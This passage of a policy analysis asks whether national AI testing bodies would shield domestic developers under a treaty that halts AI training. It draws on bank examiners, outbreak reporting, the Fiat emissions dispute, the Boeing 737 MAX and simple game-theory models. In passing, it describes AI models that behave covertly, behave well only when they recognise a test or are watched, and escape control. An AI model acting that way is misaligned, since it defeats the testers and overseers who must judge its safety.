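Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, modelled an arrangement like the one the euro area adopted in 2014, in which a central authority decides what to do about banks but relies heavily on national supervisors for information. In the model, a bank's owners take more risk than is good for society because they do not bear the full losses if it fails. The national supervisor chooses how much effort to put into inspection, and more effort makes it more likely to see the bank's true position. If it finds too much risk, it can take the bank over, but this has a downside, which may include the loss of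 a national champion, so it leaves some excessively risky banks alone.

Carletti and colleagues then give the decision to a central supervisor, which is tougher because it is less captured by local banks or because it counts more of the damage from a failure. The local supervisor still inspects the banks and must pass on whatever it learns, so it can protect a bank only by learning less. If the banks did not change their behaviour, the local supervisor would make no more effort than before, and often less, because some of its discoveries would lead to takeovers that it opposes. But tougher standards are more expensive to meet, so fewer banks comply, and the local supervisor then has more banks that are seriously risky and that it does want to catch.

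A tough central authority can lead local supervisors to inspect either more or less. In the published version of the paper, Carletti and colleagues (2021) conclude that local supervisors put more effort into inspection, and banks take less risk, if the two supervisors' policies differ only slightly, but that effort falls and banks take more risk if the policies differ a lot. Haselmann found that, in practice, local supervisors favoured larger institutions, and that central supervision removed this bias but lost some information about the banks.

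An international authority that ordered halts on the basis of national test results would be in the central supervisor's position. It would bear little of H or R, while the home government would bear most of both, so their preferences would probably differ widely. The effect that raises effort also requires some banks that the local supervisor itself wants to stop, and a government that regards all its frontier developers as vital may have none it wants to stop. The pessimistic result therefore seems the better guide to a halt treaty, at least where the authority cannot test models itself. The euro area's central authority can take any bank under its direct supervision, which Carletti and colleagues interpret as a threat that disciplines local supervisors.

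Malani and Laxminarayan's model of disease outbreaks is closer to the inequality above. A country first decides how much to spend on surveillance. If it detects an outbreak and reports it, WHO sends medical aid, which lowers the chance of a full epidemic, but trading partners impose sanctions to keep the disease out. The country reports if the sanctions cost it less than its own losses from an epidemic multiplied by how much the aid lowers the chance of one. The sanctions take the place of H + R. In the basic version, a positive test is always right, so there is no p.

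In the model, heavier sanctions also lead a country to spend less on surveillance, even if it would still report any outbreak it found. Detecting an outbreak is useful only if the country then reports it and gets aid, and sanctions reduce the net benefit of reporting. Losses from sanctions can be large. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food products, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic's domestic cost in health and productivity.

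Sanctions do not always discourage reporting, however. Trading partners sometimes restrict trade with a country because they fear it has an undetected outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, found that these sanctions encourage disclosure, because a country that already suffers for its silence has less to lose by reporting. Other countries could similarly keep a country's AI models out of their markets while they doubted the models' clean test results. The home government would then suffer some of the harm of an adverse finding even if its testers never made one.

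Better detection may help less than expected. In the 2007 version, trading partners impose heavier sanctions after a report if positive tests are more reliable, and they relax when there is no report if negative tests are more reliable. Both changes make reporting less attractive compared with not reporting, so surveillance falls and reporting may too. Better tests for misalignment could have a similar effect. If other countries would accept an alarming result as conclusive, a government that feared a halt would have more reason not to run the test.

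There is some evidence that real governments respond to these incentives. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) examined reports of meningitis to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Reporting fell after vaccination requirements for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, began in 1988, especially among countries that had earlier reported relatively few cases. After a system for providing vaccines was in place in 1996, reporting rose among countries that had previously reported no outbreaks. Changes in the disease itself could explain part of these statistical associations, but both shifts were in the direction expected from the incentives. A halt treaty could try to encourage findings in a similar way by compensating the country that makes one. In the illustrative model, a payment of 30 would lower the typical state's threshold under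 an own-firm trigger from 0.175 to 0.1.

### The mandates and independence of existing bodies

No existing body has the job of triggering an international halt, but official mandates give some idea of what governments want from their testers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out the duties of CAISI, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. CAISI was to be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government and to evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security. It was also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

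CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation would fit badly with a collective trigger, under which a foreign institute's finding could stop American training. The duty conflicts less directly with testing American models, because it concerns other governments' rules and CAISI is also supposed to look for vulnerabilities and threats in American systems. Two other parts of the mandate could matter more for leniency. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They did not include loss of control, and a halt treaty would need testers to act on early signs of it that are hard to demonstrate. CAISI was also specifically asked to look for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, although a misaligned American model might also behave covertly.

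These priorities continued into 2026. A March presentation by NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed focus areas for the centre that included spreading AI through the US economy and shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. A finding that halted American training would work against both. By November CAISI had become CAISSI, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described it as the industry's primary point of contact.

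The centre's independence has become more doubtful during the year. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that no reason had been given. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. The centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

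Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that they feared the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The AP's report gives no example of an altered finding. Burns's removal shows that the White House can quickly replace a director it dislikes. But the removal was apparently hostile to a developer, so a politically controlled body might be lenient with some domestic companies and harsh with others.

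The centre has not resumed publishing its evaluations of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. It still issues guidance on testing methods. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks.

The British institute is also part of the government, but its annual budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million, so lack of money is less likely to be the reason for a weak test. Britain also has fewer frontier developers to protect, and most of the models that matter to it come from abroad, so its H and R in the inequality are probably smaller than America's. London-based Google DeepMind is the clearest case where the institute might face a similar temptation. Because Britain depends on American developers for access, the institute could also be reluctant to offend them,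 although that would be deference to a foreign company rather than shielding of a domestic one.

The usual argument about China is that its regulators lack the independence to make a finding that the leadership opposes. The Cyberspace Administration, which comes nearest to having the necessary authority, has close ties to the Communist Party. According to Asia Society, its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. A regulator in this position would find it very hard to halt a company that senior leaders wanted to protect. Local governments might add to the problem, because officials who are rewarded for growth and investment have reasons to help a prized local developer pass inspections.

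But political control can also make a regulator strict. In 2020 Chinese authorities stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a large financial technology company, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. Asia Society expects AI warnings sent through the Cyberspace Administration to reach the top leadership quickly, so leaders who feared losing control of a model could act fast. China's civil nuclear regulators also work inside party-led ministries, yet they have a good reputation for competence and cooperate with international inspectors. A Chinese testing body would therefore probably be about as strict as the leadership wanted. Much the same may be true of the American centre, since the White House can remove its director within days.

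## How home regulators have behaved in other fields

No national body has yet had to decide whether to stop its own country's AI developers, but bank examiners, car-approval authorities, aviation regulators and health ministries have faced comparable decisions. They have often been slower or more lenient than outsiders, though not always to protect anyone. Sometimes they have acted before outsiders did.

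### Bank examinations that alternate between state and federal staff

The most systematic evidence comes from the United States, where two sets of examiners take turns rating the same banks. A state-chartered bank is supervised by both its state and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the Riegle Act of 1994, state and federal examiners have alternated, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Each examination produces a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern), which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may open branches or merge.

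Comparisons between strict and lenient regulators are usually unreliable, because banks can choose their regulator and a weak bank may choose a lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. The examiners took turns on a fixed schedule that did not depend on the bank's condition, so over many cycles both should have found the banks equally healthy on average. The data cover 1996 to 2010 and include only banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination, because weaker banks left the rotation.

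Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades. If federal and state examiners carried out the same number of examinations, federal examiners downgraded banks about 1.6 times as often. They made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, about 2.2 times as many as state examiners. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, which depend most on the examiner's judgement. Most examinations left ratings unchanged, however. At a typical bank's first federal examination, a downgrade was about 7 percentage points more likely than an upgrade, while at the state examination that followed, an upgrade was about 5 points more likely than a downgrade.

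These figures may understate the difference, because banks prepared for the tougher federal examiners. Their reported profits and bad loans began to shift in the two quarters before those examiners arrived. Alternation itself also seems to have weakened supervision. When banks moved from federal examinations every year to every other year, their ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme.

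Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the state examiners' leniency. The best supported was concern for the local economy, since a harsh rating can reduce jobs and lending in a state. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider. Lack of resources also played a part, as states that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. The economists found no support for corruption, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. In lenient states, fewer examiners moved on to jobs in private finance. But the economists also treated such moves as a sign of good examiners, so they used the same measure as evidence for the resources explanation and against the corruption one.

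The result about unemployment matters most for an AI testing body because it suggests that regulators become more lenient the more a finding would hurt their own economy, even without bribes or promises of jobs. The part of the gap that came from poor training would not count as shielding.

Leniency may also have done harm. If the gap between a bank's harsher federal ratings and its state ratings had been one standard deviation wider than usual, the bank was about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2013 that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but in the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) they wrote only that it may.

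The state regulators' association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), disputed an early version of the study. It argued that state and federal examiners work closely together, especially when a downgrade is likely, so a rating is often a joint decision. But if the two sides agreed on every rating, it should hardly matter who led the examination. CSBS also pointed out that in the early version the FDIC, which covered most of the banks, was more likely both to downgrade and to upgrade, which would make it more active rather than stricter. In the 2013 version, however, the FDIC made 60% of the downgrades in its group of banks but only 46% of the upgrades. A third objection, that the harsher rating is not always the right one, is fair, although the link with later trouble suggests that federal examiners often had good reason to be harsher.

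The association's most telling argument was that federal regulators had never taken formal enforcement action against the largest banks that taxpayers rescued in the financial crisis. In November 2008 a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks because they were running out of cash, yet their liquidity rating was still only 3. The Comptroller explained that the rating anticipated the effect of a rescue that officials had not yet approved.

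Federal examiners were strict with small local banks, but a federal agency appears to have been generous to a bank of national importance. The banks in the rotation were tiny by comparison, with average assets between $95 million and $160 million in 1996. A leading AI developer is much more like Citigroup. The study shows how distance from the local economy can make a regulator stricter, but a national AI testing body would not have that distance.

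### Car approvals after the Volkswagen scandal

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from only one national authority to sell a new car model in every member state. In September 2015, American regulators exposed Volkswagen's use of a defeat device, software that recognises an emissions test and runs the exhaust controls fully only during the test. Germany's motor authority, the KBA, then began testing other manufacturers' cars, including Fiat Chrysler's (Fortune, 2016).

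The KBA found that software in a Fiat diesel switched off emission controls after 22 minutes. According to Gardner Business Media's *Germany Wants EC to Mediate Dispute Over Fiat Diesel Emissions*, that was about two minutes longer than the official test. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test poses much the same problem.

Italy had approved the Fiat models and disputed the German findings. In September 2016 Germany asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to mediate. By January 2017, Germany wanted recalls of the Fiat 500X, the Fiat Doblò and the Jeep Renegade. A Commission spokesperson complained that Italy had not given convincing answers despite repeated requests, according to ANSA's *Berlin wants 500, Doblò, Jeep-Renegade FCA recalls* (2017). The mediation ended in a "common understanding" that Fiat should reduce the 500X's emissions. But nobody explained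 whether Germany stood by its accusation or Italy now accepted it, as EUobserver's *Much remains unclear after German-Italian spat on Fiat* pointed out.

On 17 May 2017 the Commission opened a legal case against Italy. EU law allows software that weakens emission controls if the engine needs it for protection. The Commission was concerned that Fiat Chrysler had not justified the technical need for its device, ANSA (2017) reported. Italy's transport minister, Graziano Delrio, insisted that the country's evidence showed a correct approval process, according to Euronews' *Italy in trouble over alleged Fiat Chrysler emission-test cheating* (2017). Italy later ordered a recall, but it still had not penalised the company when the Commission sent it a formal warning in December 2021, more than four and a half years after the case began, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, European Commission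 asks for application of rules on penalties*.

Germany was not a neutral accuser, since its own manufacturers compete with Fiat. Euronews lists it among seven other countries accused of policing the industry inadequately after the Volkswagen scandal. The European Commission had also opened cases against countries that had approved Volkswagen's cars and then failed to apply their penalties, according to its *Car emissions*. The KBA did make Volkswagen recall about 2.4 million cars in Germany, so it was not simply protecting the company. Still, the German and Italian governments were both more willing to order repairs than to punish their own manufacturers. A home AI testing body might similarly ask a developer for a fix when the treaty calls for a halt.

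Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, leaves car approval with national authorities but gives other countries and the Commission more power to check their work. Each country must spot-check cars already on its market. The Commission can test cars itself, require recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car, even if the home authority is reluctant to act.

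The reform relies on governments being able to test foreign cars themselves. Any government can buy a Fiat and measure its exhaust on a 25-minute drive, but AI testers have no such access to a foreign model that is still in training. Even though Germany could measure the exhaust itself, it and Italy still disagreed about whether the software was legal.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Other countries have traditionally relied on the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to judge the safety of American aircraft. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion fell on MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals but did not ground the planes, and neither did any foreign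 regulator. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

China and Indonesia grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That day the FAA said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no foreign authority had sent it data that would justify action. By then about half of the roughly 370 planes in service were out of use, according to World of Aviation's *US FAA says no basis to ground Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, and the United States did so a few hours later.

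In *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, Elwell (2019), the FAA's acting head, told Congress that the agency had acted as soon as the evidence allowed. Safety data from American airlines had shown no pattern of problems. On 13 March, investigators in Ethiopia obtained new information from the wreckage about how the plane was configured just after take-off. This information and more precise satellite tracking of the plane's flight path suggested that the two crashes might have the same cause.

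A 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general complicated this account. Some FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the plane because the crashes looked similar, but officials there and at headquarters decided against it, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. According to an Associated Press story carried by NBC San Diego, one engineer's preliminary estimate put the risk of another crash at more than 13 times the level that FAA guidelines allow. An official said the analysis implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. Nobody completed the analysis or took it through review, because detailed flight data was lacking. Elwell did not mention the analysis in his prepared statement to Congress.

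But the inspector general found that emails from those days supported the FAA's explanation that it was waiting for better data. The first flight data, which arrived on 11 March, was too rough to compare with the Lion Air records. AVweb reported that early information about the plane's configuration suggested MCAS might not have caused the crash. The inspector general thought the delay fitted the agency's habit of waiting for detailed data. If the engineer's estimate was right and the whole fleet had kept flying at a constant risk, the chance of another crash in the three days before the American grounding was about 1.4%.

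The regulators were looking at much the same crash but put the burden of proof in different places. The FAA wanted evidence that the plane was dangerous before acting, while foreign regulators grounded it until someone could show it was safe. The foreign regulators also had no MAX manufacturer to protect, so they had less to lose by being cautious. The evidence does not establish that the FAA was shielding Boeing. But an honest habit of waiting for firm data could affect an AI halt in the same way as shielding a developer, especially under a treaty that requires testers to determine that a risk is unacceptable.

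The FAA's procedures may also have contributed. HSToday reported that the agency had gone more than a decade without updating its main guidance on assessing risk after an accident, and that its engineers did not all follow the same guidance. The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it decides on urgent steps such as grounding a fleet. A written procedure would also make it easier to tell caution from favouritism.

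Foreign regulators decided for themselves when the MAX could fly again. Nine foreign authorities, including China's and the European Union's, joined the FAA and NASA in a review of how the FAA had approved the plane's automated flight controls. Elwell told Congress that the plane's return did not depend on that review. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, after checking Boeing's design changes itself instead of delegating that work to the company. The European and Canadian regulators did their own assessments and cleared it in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not fly it again until January 2023, although China's tense relations with the United States make it hard to attribute that delay to safety alone.

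The FAA moved faster in January 2024 than it had in March 2019. On 5 January a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 of the planes without waiting for foreign regulators to act. Later that month it announced that it would not let Boeing increase MAX production (FAA, *FAA Halts Boeing MAX Production Expansion*, 2024). This time a part had plainly broken, and it had happened in the United States, whereas in March 2019 the wreckage was in Ethiopia and the suspected fault was in software.

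### Disease outbreaks

When a health ministry reports an outbreak, it is reporting on its own country rather than on one of its companies. The best-known case of slow reporting is China's handling of SARS in 2002 and 2003. Early news of the disease spread through phone and internet messages in Guangdong and through ProMED-mail, a private service for reporting outbreaks. According to the Transparency Policy Project, these reports led the World Health Organization (WHO) to question the Chinese government, which then acknowledged the outbreak. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003.

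When SARS emerged, international rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The International Health Regulations of 2005, in force since June 2007, require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, whatever the disease. The WHO may also use unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them. If the government will not cooperate and the danger is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. But it cannot investigate inside a country without permission, and it cannot punish a government for failing to report.

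Under the new rules, a country that reported an outbreak honestly could still lose money. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during SARS, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Countries with no cases can suffer too. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, tourism fell across the whole continent.

*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) used data on how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to examine whether governments report late because they cannot detect outbreaks quickly or because they do not want to report them. It found evidence that unwillingness, driven by fear of trade and travel barriers, contributes to the delays. The African meningitis reports that Laxminarayan and colleagues studied also suggest this. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a study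 of field epidemiologists, found that shortages of staff, funding and diagnostic capacity slowed reporting, as did political obstacles. Outbreak reporting therefore suffered from both unwillingness and inability, as did the work of American bank examiners.

Some governments report problems quickly and suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, within days of identifying it, and many countries promptly banned flights from southern Africa. Other governments could reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to report.

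International bodies face pressure too. When the WHO declared its first emergency under the 2005 International Health Regulations, over swine flu in April 2009, critics accused it of spreading unnecessary fear, and several member states ignored its recommendations. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, reviewers criticised the international response as too slow. Some argued that a faster response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths, according to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*. An international body with the power to halt AI training would also risk blame for false alarms and for missed dangers, so taking the decision away from the home government would not remove the temptation to wait.

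### Which precedents come closest to an AI halt

Under an AI halt, the home regulator's finding would matter in other countries, the developer might be a national champion, and the evidence would often be ambiguous. Few of the precedents have all three difficulties.

| Case | Effects abroad | National champion | Ambiguous evidence | Home body's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating US banks | Very small | No | Often | More lenient than federal examiners |
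| Fiat Chrysler diesels | Approval valid across the EU | Yes | Clear measurements, disputed justification | Defended its approval, imposed no penalty by late 2021 |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Strong influence, no binding force | Yes | Yes | Last major regulator to ground the plane |
| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | Strong influence, no binding force | Yes | Little | Grounded the plane within a day |
| SARS | Trade and travel losses, spread of disease | No single company | Yes, at first | Reported months late |

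The two Boeing cases are the most useful comparison because they involved the same regulator and manufacturer. The FAA hesitated in 2019, when the evidence was unclear, and acted at once in 2024, when it was clear. Clearer evidence may not be the only reason for the difference, since criticism of the FAA's conduct in 2019 may also have made it stricter. The contrast is still worrying for tests of misalignment, because testers will rarely have evidence as obvious as a hole in the side of a plane.

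These cases probably make home regulators look worse than they usually are. The Fiat dispute, the MAX and SARS became famous because something went wrong, while the many times a national authority rejected a domestic product went largely unreported. Only the bank study compares large numbers of ordinary decisions, and the difference between examiners in that study was consistent but modest.

None of the precedents includes a collective trigger. The FAA's order covered American airlines and American territory, and every other country decided for itself. A government that reports an outbreak faces most of the resulting bans, which is closer to an own-firm trigger. In the car dispute, the favourable decision took effect abroad. A clean result for a dangerous AI model would similarly expose every member of the treaty to the risk.

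Countries that distrusted the FAA in March 2019 could simply close their airspace to the Boeing 737 MAX. A country that distrusts a clean test result for a foreign AI model can keep the product off its market, but it cannot stop the training or keep out a model that escapes. Its remaining choices are to accept the home body's result, press for better evidence, or stop honouring the agreement.

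## How suspicion of lenient testing can undo an agreement

A halt agreement can fail even if every national testing body is honest. Other governments see a clean result and perhaps a summary of the evidence, but rarely how hard the testers tried. An honest body that tests a safe model and a lenient body that tests a dangerous one can publish the same report. A foreign government therefore has to judge the report by what it already believes about the testers, and a run of clean results can make it more suspicious of them.

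### What a rival learns from a clean result

Suppose a rival government thinks each new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, meaning it meets the halt condition. The rival expects an honest testing body to catch 80% of dangerous models and a lenient one to catch 20%. It thinks the foreign testing body is as likely to be lenient as honest. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither type raises false alarms.

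An honest body then gives a clean result to 1 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 76%, of all the models it tests. A lenient body does so for 1 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 94%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives more weight to whichever explanation made the evidence more likely. After one clean result, the probability that the body is lenient is

(0.5 × 0.94) / (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.76) ≈ 0.55

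Each further clean result multiplies the odds of leniency by 0.94/0.76, or about 1.24, so after five in a row the probability of leniency reaches about 74%. The rival has reasoned correctly, even though all five models may have been safe and the testers may have been honest throughout.

Growing suspicion also makes later results less reassuring. If the rival knew that the testing body was honest, a clean result would cut the rival's estimate of the danger from 30% to about 8%. When the rival thinks leniency is as likely as not, the first clean result cuts the estimate only to 18%, and by the sixth model a clean result cuts it only to 22%.

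A single finding would do much to restore the body's reputation. In this example, honest bodies make findings four times as often as lenient ones, so one finding after five clean results would lower the rival's belief that the body is lenient from 74% to about 42%. But an honest body that tests only safe models will never have a finding to make, and it might be tempted to condemn a borderline model to prove its independence.

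The effect is much weaker if the rival thinks dangerous models are rare. If it thinks each model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, five clean results raise its suspicion of leniency from 50% to only 54%. The effect is also weaker if lenient testing still catches many dangerous models. If a lenient body caught 60% of them, five clean results would raise the rival's suspicion to only 59%. But if the rival thought an honest body would catch 95% of dangerous models, its suspicion would rise to 80%, because such a body would probably have found something by then.

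Later evidence about the models would help too. If the rival learned for certain that all five were safe, its belief would return to 50%, since both kinds of body clear every safe model. But a model that has caused no visible harm may still be dangerous, especially if it behaves well when it expects to be watched.

### When honesty depends on expecting honesty

Suspicion matters most when a government would test honestly if it expected others to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The table gives illustrative payoffs to one country, depending on how its own testing body and the other country's behave.

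| Own body | Other body honest | Other body lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 0 |
| Lenient | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both test honestly, because they avoid the danger and neither falls behind. If only one does, it halts its own developers while the other's continue. The lenient country gains ground but faces the risk from its own models.

Let q be the probability that the other body is honest. Honest testing then has an expected payoff of 4q, and lenient testing has one of 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Honest testing has the higher expected payoff only if q is above two-thirds. A government that thinks the other body is only slightly more likely than not to be honest therefore does better by testing leniently, even though it would prefer an agreement that everyone kept.

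Combining the two examples shows how a government could lose trust in a foreign testing body. A government that begins 80% confident in the body's honesty would be only 63% confident after four clean results, if it thinks each model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. At that point, its best choice becomes testing its own developers leniently. With a 5% chance of danger, the switch would take 23 clean results. This calculation assumes that a body's honesty is fixed, but it can change with the body's director or budget.

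A government may also expect testers it believes are honest today to become lenient. If Beijing thinks Washington doubts Chinese test results, it can expect Washington to relax American testing in response, which gives Beijing a reason to relax its own first. Compensating a country that makes a finding would reduce this fear. If compensation raised the payoff for being honest alone from 0 to 1, honest testing would be the better choice whenever q was above one half.

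In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a government does better by being lenient whatever the other side does. Raising the payoff for being lenient alone from 3 to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Even a government certain of the other side's honesty would then go easy on its own developers, so suspicion would not be the cause of the failure, and better information about foreign testers would not fix it by itself. The countries would need to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties. Which game a government faces depends on how much it fears its own models and how much it would lose from a halt. Two governments that both prefer mutual honesty to being lenient alone could still fail to achieve it because each thinks the other faces a prisoner's dilemma.

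### Breakdowns when nobody has cheated

Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish cheating later. This works well only if they can see who cheated. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed cooperation between players who cannot see who cheated.

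In their model, the members of a cartel agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a member has cheated by producing more, or only that demand was weak. The firms therefore stop limiting production for a fixed period whenever the price falls below a set level, and then resume cooperation. If they set the price level and the period well, no firm ever cheats. Price wars still break out when demand is weak enough, and the firms start them knowing that nobody cheated, because cheating would begin to pay if they let low prices pass.

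A halt treaty could have a similar rule, under which members suspend the agreement and stop relying on one another's test results for a year after any incident. Suppose the members test ten models a year, and half of the dangerous models they clear later cause a visible incident. With the earlier figures, 3% of models would cause an incident under honest testing and 12% under lenient testing. The members would then suspend the agreement in about 26% of years if every testing body were honest, and in 72% if all were lenient. Waiting for a second incident in the same year would cut undeserved suspensions to about 3% of years, but lenient bodies would then avoid suspension in about two-thirds of years.

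The comparison with a cartel is imperfect. An incident can be traced to the body that cleared the AI model, while any firm could have caused a low price. The firms in the economic model also hold no false beliefs, whereas a government that has just seen a cleared AI model cause harm may sincerely but mistakenly believe that the testers lied, which would make cooperation harder to resume. Most importantly, a price war costs a cartel some profit, but a year of unrestrained training could produce an AI model that nobody can control.

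### How agreements fail under each trigger

Under an own-firm trigger, an agreement is most likely to fail quietly. If Washington suspects that Chinese testers are clearing dangerous models, it will expect any American finding to benefit Chinese developers. It can then shorten its own tests without accusing anyone or leaving the treaty. Beijing sees still fewer American findings, grows more suspicious and shortens its tests too, so the treaty remains in force but no country ever makes a finding.

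If a developer has already been the subject of a finding, its government might secretly let the training continue as a hedge. Wagman argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. On this argument, a government that believes its rivals are secretly advancing has good reason to defect.

Countries have less reason to match a rival's leniency under a collective trigger, because a finding makes the rival stop too. Suspicion is more likely to cause trouble after a finding. A country whose own testers have cleared a similar model may demand evidence that the finder is unwilling to share. It may also announce a halt but secretly continue a training run, in case others are doing the same. If another member detects the secret run, it will probably mistake this precaution for an attempt to win the race, and resume its own training. A government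 that thinks the halt is already failing may then withdraw. If that government's country has the leading developers, the remaining members have little reason to stay.

A government may also suspect that a foreign finding is sabotage. The earlier example had no false alarms, so a finding proved that the model was dangerous. Suppose instead that the leading country thinks there is a 50% chance that the foreign body is hostile and would condemn any model it tested. After a finding, the country should put the chance of hostility at about 81% and the chance that the model is dangerous at only 44%. It could therefore dismiss a correct warning in good faith. Because foreigners also suspect that the home body's clean results shield its developers, neither kind of result may do much to settle whether a model is dangerous.

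### The "free pass" complaint of 2026

Suspicion about uneven testing is already part of the debate over AI. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article for Just Security, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, complained that much of the international AI policy community had scrutinised American models while giving China "a free pass". His main example was the UK AI Security Institute, whose publications had covered only American systems until 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone British assessment.

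Remler also argued that American developers test rigorously and publish extensive documentation while Chinese developers do neither. Some evidence supports the point about publication. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

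These figures show less public scrutiny of Chinese models, which is different from lenient testing. The British institute had reasons to concentrate on American models, which were generally more capable and whose developers gave it early access. It tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A body with limited staff could sensibly start with the most capable systems, but capability is not the only consideration, because anyone can download Kimi K3 and remove its safeguards. The complaint also applies poorly to CAISI, which by Remler's own count had published five reports on Chinese models since January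 2025.

The British institute does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly. Another article, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), proposed a rule that would meet the objection, though it was not written as a reply. The rule would require all models, wherever they come from, to be tested for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and could make market access depend on passing.

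American policy had just moved the other way. In early August the White House told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not have to go through the government's new safety tests, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). The programme was voluntary, and American testers can download such models once they are public. But American developers could still see the tests as a burden their Chinese competitors escaped.

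Remler's article also gives Chinese officials grounds for the opposite suspicion. It proposes using test results as the technical basis for restricting Chinese models in the United States, and separately urges Washington to "degrade" China's AI developers. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder which of these aims an American finding served. Chinese authorities have made a similar accusation against an American company. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor users.

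Even an ordinary delay can look suspicious. Remler, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that American testers examined China's DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. If the model had been American, Beijing might well have called the same delay an attempt to shield its developer.

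### The 23 Chinese swimmers

Sport offers a fuller example of how such a dispute develops. National anti-doping agencies test their own countries' athletes and rule on most positive results, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) can appeal against their decisions.

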